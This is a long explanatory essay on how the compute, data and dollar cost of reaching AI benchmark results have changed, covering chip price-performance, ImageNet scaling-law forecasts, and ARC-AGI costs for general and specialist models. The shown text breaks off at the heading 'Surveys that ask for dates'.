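Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. That rate doubles performance per dollar every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average rate since 2016 is similar. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the peak performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times as high, a gain of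 about 49% a year.

For example, training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and EfficientNet can reach the same ImageNet score with 44 times less compute. Suppose every chip runs at 25% of its peak, an H100-class chip rents for $2 an hour, and rental prices are proportional to purchase prices. The GB300 delivers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the P100 delivers about a sixteenth of the H100's.

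| Cost of reaching AlexNet's score | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | $17 | 45 cents |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 38 cents | 1 cent |

Methods contribute a factor of 44 and chips a factor of 37, which multiply to about 1,600. The true factor could be well below that, because peak performance often depends on number formats that an image classifier may not be able to train in. EfficientNet's many small operations also probably use less of a large chip's capacity than AlexNet's did.

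Prices can also fall much faster for a while. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, tried to train an ImageNet network to about ResNet-50's accuracy as cheaply as possible. The cost fell from $2,323 in the original benchmark to $12.60 less than a year after the contest was announced, a factor of 184. Neither chips nor methods improve that quickly on their own. Hernandez and Brown point out that the price also falls when cloud services get cheaper and entrants use each chip more fully, and the first entries had presumably left a lot of room for both.

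Multiplying Hernandez and Brown's 1.7 times a year by Epoch AI's 1.49 gives a forecast that the cost of computation will fall about 2.5-fold a year, or 100-fold in five years. Replacing Hernandez and Brown's rate with Erdil and Besiroglu's faster one gives about 750-fold in five years. The difference between these forecasts hardly matters for most narrow tasks, because computation is already a small part of the cost of repeating a result. Free computation would have cut the repeat cost of the mango grader by only 8%.

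### Why the next result can still cost more

The compute needed to match an old ImageNet score fell while the compute needed to reach a new one rose steeply. By 2014, GoogLeNet could match AlexNet with 4.3 times less compute. A year later, an ensemble of six networks by He and colleagues matched the human annotator. Its largest network took about 66 times as much compute as AlexNet, and all six together took about 190 times as much.

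Leading language models show the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and their training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, even though chips and methods improved throughout. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model to get a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but much of the progress on advanced benchmarks needed more expensive models.

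Whether the next result costs more than the last depends on how much harder it is and how long developers wait. Suppose halving the error takes ten times the compute, and the cost of any fixed result falls 2.5-fold a year. A group that tries to halve the error one year after the first result would pay four times what that result cost. It would have to wait two and a half years to pay the same amount. Better methods make the harder result cheaper, but developers competing to be first seldom wait for the full benefit.

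*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this distinction in a model of AI systems doing AI research. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks it can perform. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and neither can replace the other. A steep fall in the cost of repeating a result is evidence only about efficiency, because AI could already perform the task.

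Records of the compute needed to repeat a result also start too late to show what the first success required. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, the Atari program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. The trend lines leave out whatever compute AlphaGo's developers saved by inventing a better method, because nobody scaled DQN that far. OpenAI describes some AI research as moving in two stages, in which a new capability first takes a great deal of compute and refined versions then need much less.

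Some repeats that need little compute also depend on compute-intensive earlier work that the figure for the final run leaves out. EfficientNet's design came partly from an automated search through many candidate networks, and the 44-fold saving doesn't include the compute for that search. A distilled network learns from a larger one that has already been trained. A group attempting a result for the first time has neither the finished design nor the larger network, and has to run the search itself.

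## Can the data and compute for human level be predicted in advance?

The first group to attempt a result has no finished system to copy, so it has to estimate the resources needed from smaller experiments or from the history of similar results. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu in 2019 and a team led from MIT in 2020 published such estimates for cutting a program's error on ImageNet to 5%. Baidu's figures imply roughly 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $16,000 at the rental prices used for DeepFace. The MIT team estimated 10²⁸ FLOP and $100 billion.

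### The learning curve as a formula

On many tasks, a program's error falls with the number of training examples roughly as

error = a × m^b,

where m is the number of examples, and a and b are constants that researchers measure by experiment. Because b is negative, the error shrinks as m grows. This kind of formula is a power law, and on logarithmic axes it makes a straight line with slope b.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured these curves for image classification, speech recognition, translation and text prediction. They trained networks on subsets of each dataset, about doubling the subset size at each step, and looked for the best network size for each subset. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

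A full learning curve has three regions. With very little data, a network can only guess, and on ImageNet this lasted until there were about 25 images per category. The power-law region follows, and on ImageNet it continued up to 800 images per category, the largest subset in the experiment. Eventually the curve must flatten, because some errors remain however much data there is. For example, a photograph may be too blurred to identify, and a correct answer counts as an error if the image is mislabeled. Hestness and colleagues never reached this floor on a real task, so they couldn't locate it.

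In their tests, b was between −0.07 and −0.35, while theory had suggested −0.5 or −1. Better network designs lowered a but left b almost unchanged. If that holds generally, a value of b measured on today's networks will also apply to better ones, which makes a forecast possible.

To find the data needed for a target error, divide the formula for the target by the formula for the current system. The constant a cancels, leaving

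data needed ÷ data now = (target error ÷ current error)^(1/b).

The amount of data needed depends heavily on b. Halving the error takes 4 times the data if b is −0.5, about 9 times if it is −0.309, and about 36,000 times if it is −0.066.

### Baidu's projections for five tasks

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, applied the formula to targets that they took from experts and earlier studies. For ImageNet, the best error was 19.4%, the target was 5% and b was −0.309:

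(5 ÷ 19.4)^(1/−0.309) ≈ 80.

The published estimate is that the network would need 81 times as much data, or about 103 million labelled photographs instead of 1.3 million. The number of parameters grows more slowly, as the 0.57th power of the amount of data, so the network would need 12 times as many, or 732 million.

| Task | Error in 2019 | Target | b | Data | Network size | One pass on one chip |
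|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | −0.066 | 100× | 23× | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | −0.092 | 971× | 456× | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces | 12% | −0.128 | 750× | 90× | 44 years |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% of characters | 4% | −0.291 | 33× | 6.6× | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% of images | 5% | −0.309 | 81× | 12× | 84 days |

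Nats and bits measure how uncertain a model is about the next word or character, so lower is better. The last column is a best case for a chip similar to Nvidia's V100.

Hestness and colleagues warned that training would take decades to centuries on the systems then available, but their figures support this only for the three language tasks. For speech or images, about a hundred chips could have completed a pass through the training data in less than a day. Even for the word model, they described a setup with a simpler network and 2,048 chips that would finish a pass in about a week.

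Some of the inputs are wrong or doubtful. The forecast cites Russakovsky and colleagues for its 5% target for images, which apparently comes from their annotator's top-5 error of 5.1%. The 19.4% is a top-1 error, which counts an image as wrong unless the program's first answer matches the label, and 5% is much harder to reach by that measure. A network had already beaten the human score in 2015, four years before the forecast, with a top-5 error of 4.49%.

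In the speech row, going from 9.5% to 4% with the printed b takes about 20 times the data. The printed figure of 33 times would fit a target of 3.4%. For characters, the printed values give 836 times the data. Rounding b to −0.09 changes the slope by 0.002 and raises the result to 971 times, an increase of 16%.

### A curve through a thousand papers

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues at MIT collected published results instead of training networks, and compared each system's error with the compute it used. The first edition drew on 1,058 papers and the 2022 edition on 1,527, but most gave too little information about compute to be useful. Even in the 2022 edition, the main ImageNet curve is based on 80 models.

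In theory, cutting the error by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data. If the network must always have more parameters than there are examples, it also grows by at least k², so compute grows by at least k⁴. In published ImageNet results, compute rose much faster than this minimum. In the first edition, it rose as the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. In the second edition, the power was about 12.5, so halving the error took more than 5,000 times the compute, with a 95% interval from 1,500 to 17,500.

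| Projection for 5% error on ImageNet | 2020 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Record error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Compute, if the curve is a power law | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost, if the curve is a power law | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Compute, if the curve is exponential | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |

The two types of curve fitted the existing results about equally well, but in 2020 their predictions for the target differed by a factor of 100 million.

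The $100 billion estimate is also too high for a ninth-power relationship. At that rate, cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute and costs around $2 billion. The published projection was 100,000 times the compute, which fits a 14th power. Thompson and colleagues got that higher exponent from a cruder measure of compute, based on the hardware's running time and speed.

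Projections for other tasks were even less stable. On MS COCO, a test of locating objects in photographs, the compute projected to reach a 30% error fell a billionfold in two years, from 10³² FLOP in the first edition to 10²³ in the second. The error used as the starting point fell only from 46.7% to 38.7%.

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), a magazine article by Thompson and colleagues, projected that if recent gains continued, the best systems would reach 5% error by 2025, and training one would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They didn't expect anyone to pay for this. They thought researchers would find cheaper methods or abandon the problem, and they presented the figures as a measure of how much efficiency had to improve. By 2024, Gabriel Manso, a member of the team, was using the New York comparison for 3% error, according to the Computing Community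 Consortium (2024).

### One network or the whole field?

Baidu's researchers measured how particular types of network improved with more data. Thompson and colleagues object to forecasts from such experiments because a steep curve may only show that the small versions of a network perform badly. Their example is NASNet, an image classifier whose published versions improve quickly with size. Extending its curve to the compute of a much larger network gives a predicted error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than the record in 2022. If NASNet scaled that well, somebody would probably have built the larger version.

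A curve fitted to results from across the field includes new methods as they arrive, which helps with long forecasts. But the networks it compares differ in design, training data and tuning as well as compute, so its slope doesn't show how extra compute would affect any one of them. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *preprint the computational limits of deep learning*, a critic complained that the paper's first edition ignored earlier research on scaling. The second edition discusses that research at length.

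### ImageNet: a target below the floor

In 2026 the best networks still had a top-1 error of about 9% on ImageNet's original labels, so the forecast of 5% by 2025 was wrong. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a new best of 89.3% accuracy, or 10.7% error, for networks whose parameters stay fixed while a simple classifier is trained on their output.

Developers did try much more data. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined a network with three billion parameters that had trained on JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion images, and then on ImageNet. The network had four times as many parameters as Baidu's projection called for and trained on about 30 times as many images, and its top-1 error was 10.5%.

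Wrong labels explain much of the shortfall. Volkov and colleagues rechecked all 50,000 validation images and found the original label wrong for 8.6% of those that show a valid object. Even a perfect program would have to reproduce many of these mistakes to get down to 5% error. Both teams had therefore estimated what it would take to reach a score that no accurate program could get. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had named mislabelled data as a cause of the error floor, but the 2019 projection extended the power law below that floor.

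A floor also distorts the slope. Suppose a program's real error halves from 8% to 4%, and wrong labels add six points each time. The measured error falls from 14% to 10%, a drop of less than a third, and a researcher who doesn't know about the labels will conclude that progress now takes far more data or compute. This may partly explain why the estimated power rose from 9 to 12.5 between the two editions.

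Whether programs have reached 5% error when scored with better labels depends on who did the relabelling. Vasudevan and colleagues' network had an error of 3.7% on a set of 20,000 images whose labels accept any object in the picture. Five reviewers then checked the 676 answers marked wrong and found that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a bad label, which lowered the error to 2.1%. They rechecked only these answers, so their review could hardly have raised the error. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were obvious, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

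Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026) had annotators relabel all 31,250 images in 625 categories and got a less flattering result. EVA-02, the best network they tested, had an error of about 10% by both the old and new labels. Half of the images show a single kind of object and have the same label in both sets, and on these its error was 3.6%. On the 1,894 images that show a single kind of object but originally had the wrong label, its error was 73%.

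So programs have reached a 5% error on clear images with correct labels, but not on the whole test as Kisel and colleagues score it. EVA-02, one of these programs, has 304 million parameters, according to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025), less than half of the 732 million Baidu projected. It also learned from another trained network, which Baidu's formula doesn't account for. In the second edition of their paper, Thompson and colleagues estimate that a 9% error takes about 10²³ FLOP and costs around $1 million. That compute is more than ten times what Baidu's figures imply for 5%, if training takes 80 passes, but the cost is a tiny fraction of $100 billion.

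Face verification shows the same flattening without any target set by experts. The first tenfold increase in FaceNet's photographs cut its misses from 23.7% to 14.9%, which gives a b of about −0.2. Continuing that line predicts 9.4% after the next tenfold increase, but the actual figure was 13.8%. The forecast went only one step beyond the data, yet it predicted about five times the actual improvement.

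### Speech and translation

Baidu measured its speech recogniser on its own recordings, so outsiders can't say whether anyone has met the 4% target. On the public Switchboard test, Thompson and colleagues list a record word error rate of 4.3% by 2022, from an IBM system. IBM's best human transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%, so programs had passed at least one careful human baseline. Developers also collected more speech than the projection required. Whisper used 680,000 hours, 57 times the 11,940 hours in Baidu's experiments, though it had to cover many languages. On Switchboard, IBM's gains between 2015 and 2017 came from better methods rather than more speech.

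Translation offers even less evidence. Baidu counted the word pieces that models got wrong from German to English, while most later work uses BLEU, a score for how closely a translation overlaps with a reference version. Thompson and colleagues treated 100 minus BLEU as an error rate and set a target of 30% for English to French. The record error rate fell only from 54.4% to 53.6% between editions of their paper. A good translator who chose different words from the reference would also score badly, so 30% may be below the lowest achievable error rate here as well.

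### Text prediction, where the scale was about right

Baidu's two text targets, 2.48 nats per word and about 0.7 bits per character, are equivalent because its dataset has about five characters per word. They came from old estimates of how predictable English is, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. *LLMZip* (2023), a paper on compressing text with a language model, cites an earlier estimate that this value is at most 1.3 bits per character.

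*Llamazip* (2025) reports that LLMZip got down to 0.84 bits on a document that its language model had probably not seen in training. That is about three quarters of the way from Baidu's starting point to its target, but it was measured on different text, and scores depend heavily on the text. Llamazip, a similar program, needed 2.07 bits on average for its own documents. A newer model may also have seen the test document in training, which would make its predictions too good, so a low score wouldn't prove that the target has been met.

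The projected scale was much closer to what happened. Baidu's character model would have had 146 billion parameters and trained on 3.4 trillion characters, needing about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one pass. Four years later, Meta's Llama 2 had about half as many parameters and trained on perhaps eight trillion characters, using 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training it took 1.72 million chip-hours, or 196 years on one chip. "Centuries" was therefore a fair estimate of the work but a poor estimate of how long training would take, since 2,000 chips could do the same work in five weeks.

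Hestness and colleagues had assumed that developers would use recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, and urged chip designers to support them with more memory. But developers switched to transformers, which process many positions at once and make better use of a large number of chips. Baidu's calculation also left out a reason for spending so much, which was that the resulting models could do far more than predict text.

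### Can compute predict a benchmark score?

Since 2024, most research on this question has been about language models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual two-step method. Researchers first fit a curve relating training compute to loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and then fit another relating loss to the benchmark score. Forecasters have to fit the constants again for each new model or benchmark because they don't carry over.

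Researchers disagree about how well these predictions work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that in most cases benchmark scores followed no predictable curve, even when the training and validation data stayed the same. Some scores got worse with scale, some showed no trend and some jumped suddenly. Five months later, however, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reported that a simple formula linked training compute directly to accuracy.

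*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes formulas that predict benchmark scores from pretraining compute as working in controlled settings, where a developer changes the amount of compute and little else. An outsider comparing models from different companies has no such control. Post-training can raise a model's score substantially without adding to its pretraining compute. If developers train on material similar to the test, scores may also look more predictable than the underlying ability is.

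Forecasts also become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this by withholding the results of the model trained with the most compute and predicting them from models trained with less. On the benchmark in question, forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute, and unreliable when they had less. By that standard, the ImageNet forecasts extrapolated too far. Baidu's assumed 81 times the data and a network 12 times as large, which requires roughly 1,000 times the compute per pass through the data. MIT's 2020 forecast extended to 100,000 times the compute of the record system.

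Errors can be small over a shorter range. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) predicted language models' accuracy on 66 tasks. A standard S-shaped curve was off by 3.56 percentage points on average. A neural network that learned from other public models' training histories was off by 1.99 points, and it also worked on tasks and types of model it hadn't seen. This helps a developer who already has results from early in a training run, but it can't be used before the first experiments to predict how much compute and data a task will need.

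Choosing which curve shape to fit is still a problem, as it was for the ImageNet forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the scores of language models during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and gets a reward for right answers. One curve rises by the same number of points each time compute doubles, and the other levels off. Both fitted the observed scores well, but which one better predicted later results varied by benchmark and training run.

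## How do general-purpose models change the cost of a narrow result?

The developers of DeepFace and AlphaGo Zero built each system for one job, so its entire cost went toward that job. The developer of a general-purpose model trains it once on a broad range of material, and anyone can then give it a narrow test with little or no further training. The added cost of getting that result from the existing model may be a few dollars, while the shared cost of developing the model, with all its other abilities, may be many millions.

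Narrow systems had a milder form of this problem. Google's retina program, for instance, started with a network already trained on ImageNet. But the total compute was small, so it hardly mattered how the cost was divided. With a large language model, that division can change the cost of a result a millionfold.

### Puzzles with a price list

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes the cost of many results next to the score. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who devised the test, meant it to measure general reasoning, but it is one well-defined task with its own score. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, instead consists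 of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

The human baselines listed for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measure different things. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 is the score of one person who tried 100 hidden puzzles, according to an online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, explains that the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so no one person had to solve them all. Data Phoenix puts the average participant's score at 60%, while the post calculates about 53%.

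Human participants cost $17 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, according to Data Phoenix. The organisers paid each participant $115 to $150 to attend, plus $5 for each puzzle solved.

### Three bills for one score

DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 at 4 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The average person scores about the same but costs more than 400 times as much. The test has 120 puzzles, so the added cost was $4.80.

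ARC Prize lists no training cost for V4 Flash. The $5.87 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 and R1 can serve as a proxy, although it covers only final runs and V4 Flash may have cost a very different amount. The cost of the puzzle result could include all of this shared training cost, a portion of it, or none.

| How much of the shared cost to charge | Cost of the 61.4% score |
|---|---|
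| All | $5.87 million |
| A share, split equally among 38 benchmarks | about $154,000 |
| A share, in proportion to use | $5.36 |
| None | $4.80 |

The 38 benchmarks are those that Ho and colleagues used to compare language models. The split by use assumes that customers buy $50 million worth of the model's output over its life. On that assumption, training adds about 12 cents to every dollar of use, or 56 cents to the cost of this test. Both splits are defensible, but one gives a figure almost 29,000 times the other. Accountants face the same problem with any process that makes several products at once, and no calculation can settle which split is right.

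Counting the full cost of training the general model makes sense for a group that has no such model and wants one only for these puzzles. Epoch AI's FLOP counts likewise include all the compute used to pretrain a network. Counting none of the training cost suits a user deciding whether to run an existing model. Counting a share helps in judging whether the original training was worth its cost, as long as the method of splitting is stated.

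The $4.80 may already include some of the training cost, because a developer can set its prices high enough to recover it. This is less likely for V4 Flash than for most commercial models. DeepSeek has released the model's parameters, so other companies can run it, and competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it.

### What o3 spent on thinking

The added cost can be large. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the second test, reports that o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 a puzzle. With far more computation it scored 88%, at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle.

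The second price is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about $3,000 in *The Price of Progress*. OpenAI wasn't selling this version, so estimators had to use another model's price, and their choice of model probably explains much of the difference between estimates. A hundred puzzles would have cost $300,000 at the low estimate and $2 million at the high one. Both figures are more than the cost of the final training run for most of the narrow systems covered so far.

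The compute ratio is more informative than the dollar cost. Data Phoenix reports that the 88% result used about 172 times as many resources as the 76% result. The additional test-time compute halved the error rate from 24% to 12%, with no change to the model's training.

Some of this computation goes to longer chains of reasoning, and some to attempting the same puzzle many times and taking the most common answer. ARC Prize found that accuracy rises as developers combine these methods, but efficiency falls steeply. Repeated attempts accounted for much of o3's cost.

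By July 2026, V4 Flash had scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents a puzzle. The price of roughly matching o3's best score had fallen by a factor of between 150,000 and a million in nineteen months. The starting price was extremely high, so this drop is a poor guide to how fast prices usually fall.

The leading models have since come close to the maximum score on the first two tests. ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026, show ten entries tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, half a percentage point above the human figure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads on ARC-AGI-2 with 95.8%.

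### More thought, smaller bill

On ARC-AGI-3, extra reasoning has sometimes reduced the total cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of full test runs at several effort levels. With the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. At maximum effort, it used more reasoning at each step but needed fewer moves to finish a game, so it made fewer calls in total.

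Running the same model with different software, which preserved the model's reasoning between moves, raised the score to 99.9% and cut the cost to $18,817. The cost of reaching a score therefore depends partly on the program around the model, which engineers can improve without new training.

### Seven million parameters

Some researchers took the opposite approach and trained very small networks on little except ARC puzzles. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model of 2025, which has seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its draft answer. The paper describing it won the top paper prize in that year's ARC Prize contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the model at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for $252, or $2.10 a puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a similar network with 27 million parameters, scored 2.0% for $201.

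A small network can cost more per puzzle than a general-purpose model. V4 Flash's price per puzzle was about a fiftieth of the Tiny Recursive Model's cost, and it solved eight times as many puzzles. The cost gap is partly because small networks of this kind train on the examples in the test puzzles, so their costs probably include training that a general model's price leaves out.

Later specialist models cost much less. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trains from scratch in an hour and a half on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. It learns from the public training puzzles and from the solved examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network also learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, which lets it handle many different rules. Vakde reports about the same ARC-AGI-1 score as the two recursive networks, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

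Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot as a minimalist experiment. AlexNot uses no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%.

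### Specialists against general models

A fair cost comparison needs a from-scratch system and a general model with the same score, and few such pairs exist above the lowest scores. On ARC-AGI-2, the best from-scratch result in the table's sources is much lower than the score an ordinary general model gets for a few cents.

| Solver | Approach | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Training not in that cost |
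|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program search | 13.3% (public puzzles) | $0.000035 | None |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small network trained for ARC | 7.8% | $2.10 | Probably little |
| 2025 contest winner | Adapted language model | 24% | $0.20 | Base model, practice puzzles |
| Frieder's contest entry, 2026 | Compressed language model | 87.2% | about $0.20 | Base model, compression, further training |
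| DeepSeek V4 Flash | General model as sold | 61.4% | $0.04 | The whole model |
| Average person | – | 60% | $17 | – |

The strongest ARC contest entries start from general models, although their developers specialize them for ARC and run them on a fixed budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computation for 120 puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters. To run it on four L4 chips, the developers removed some parts of the network and stored others at low numerical precision. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy checks their work. If an L4 rents for about $1 an hour and the run covers 240 hidden puzzles, the twelve-hour run costs about 20 cents per puzzle, excluding the cost of training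 Qwen, which someone else had already paid.

Networks trained from scratch have also improved. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% in the 2026 contest. It has about eleven times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model and scored between four and five times as high. But the contest's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

On ARC-AGI-1, how much more the general route costs depends on how much of the model's training cost is counted. Vakde spent 67 cents on the whole test, including training, and scored 44%. V4 Flash scores 89% and costs $2 to run on a hundred puzzles. If its shared training cost is left out, the general route costs three times as much for twice the score. If all of that cost is counted, and V4 Flash cost as much to train as V3 and R1, the general route costs nearly nine million times as much.

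The cheaper approach can also change within months. In December 2025, ARC Prize compared the winning contest system, which scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20. Eight months later, V4 Flash scored higher than both and cost less per puzzle than either.

Specialised models can still beat general ones. On ImageNet's corrected labels, GPT-5.4 scored about 14 points below the specialised EVA-02, so the general model's low added cost came with a clearly worse result.

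### How fast does the price of a score fall?

Single comparisons, such as the one between o3 and V4 Flash, exaggerate the change in cost because people choose them for being striking. *The Price of Progress* uses many models instead. Gundlach and colleagues used archived web pages to find what providers charged per token between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these token counts by the prices to get the cost of running each benchmark once, since a newer model may cost less per token but use far more tokens.

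They then fitted

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The constant c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main analysis keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Fall in price per year at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
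|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Best-value open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Best-value open models, without cheaper chips | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All open models, without cheaper chips | 0.85× | 1.9× |

The estimate that better methods cut the price about threefold a year comes from the best-value open models. Anyone can host an open model, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay near the cost of the computation, leaving little profit for competition to reduce. They assume that chips of a given performance get 30% cheaper each year, so they divide the yearly fall in price by 1.43 and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress, a broad term here that includes better training data and distillation.

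This estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Among all open models, the science benchmark shows no clear improvement once the effect of cheaper chips is removed. The estimated factor by which the price fell is 0.85, which means a slight rise, with a 90% interval from 0.4 to 1.7. Buyers who choose the best-value models may still get the threefold saving, but a typical new model doesn't offer it. For SWE-bench Verified, the main fit has only 13 data points, and its interval runs from a rise in price to a 32-fold fall.

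How fast the price falls also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

A model with a higher price per token does not always cost more to run. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks, so a run cost about the same, and it scored two points higher. On a broader set of tests, the two models scored the same, and Astra cost more because its token savings did not offset its higher price.

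### A million mangoes

Whether a specialist model or a general one is cheaper depends on volume, because a specialist costs almost nothing to run once it is built, while a general model's user pays for each use but not for building it. The repeat cost of the mango grader was $6,500. Suppose a general model could grade mangoes equally well, reading each photograph as 1,000 tokens and replying in ten. At GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, each mango would cost about one cent, and the specialist would pay for itself after roughly 620,000 mangoes. A packing line that handles ten mangoes a second would reach that number in about 17 hours.

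General models remove most of the cost of trying a narrow task for the first time, but much less of the cost of doing it at scale. A grower who sorts a few thousand items a year should use a general model. A border agency that compares millions of faces has good reason to keep a small dedicated network, even if a general model matches its accuracy.

### Had the model seen the test?

A high score reached with little additional compute, data or engineering is impressive only if the model is solving the problem rather than reproducing memorized answers. DeepFace's developers could compare the names in their training set with those in LFW. There is no such simple check for a model trained on a large part of the web, where LFW's photographs of public figures have been available with their names for well over a decade. Such a model might score well on LFW by matching faces, recognizing famous people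 or using memorized photographs.

Language models tested on ARC receive each grid as rows of digits, without being told which colour each digit stands for. ARC Prize found that one model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, which suggests that its training included ARC puzzles, though not necessarily the hidden ones.

ARC Prize's main defence against leaked answers is to keep some puzzles secret. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which could leak because the puzzles pass through the companies' computers. It reserves a fully private set for the contest, where programs run without internet access. Chen's 91.25% came from the private set and was only a few points below the best commercial score on the semi-private one. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of general models' performance on ARC-AGI-2, though they might explain the last few points.

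Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from practising on similar ones. The team that won in 2025 used large numbers of synthetic puzzles to reach 24%. This is legitimate, but the full cost of practice bought for ARC should count towards the cost of the ARC result. If just 1% of a $5.87 million training budget went on puzzles of this type, the added cost of V4 Flash's score would be nearly $59,000 instead of $4.80, though the price per puzzle would look the same.

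The other defence is to write a new test. On 9 July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, then four months old. Skill at the older puzzles had not carried over to the new games, perhaps because they require exploration as well as reasoning. By 2 September, GPT-6 had reached 99.95%. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal.

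## What do these costs imply for forecasts of specific milestones?

OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 8% to almost 100% between July and early September 2026. Forecasters trying to predict when a jump like that will happen can look at what experts expected of earlier milestones and at the compute, data and engineering needed to reach them.

### Surveys that ask for dates

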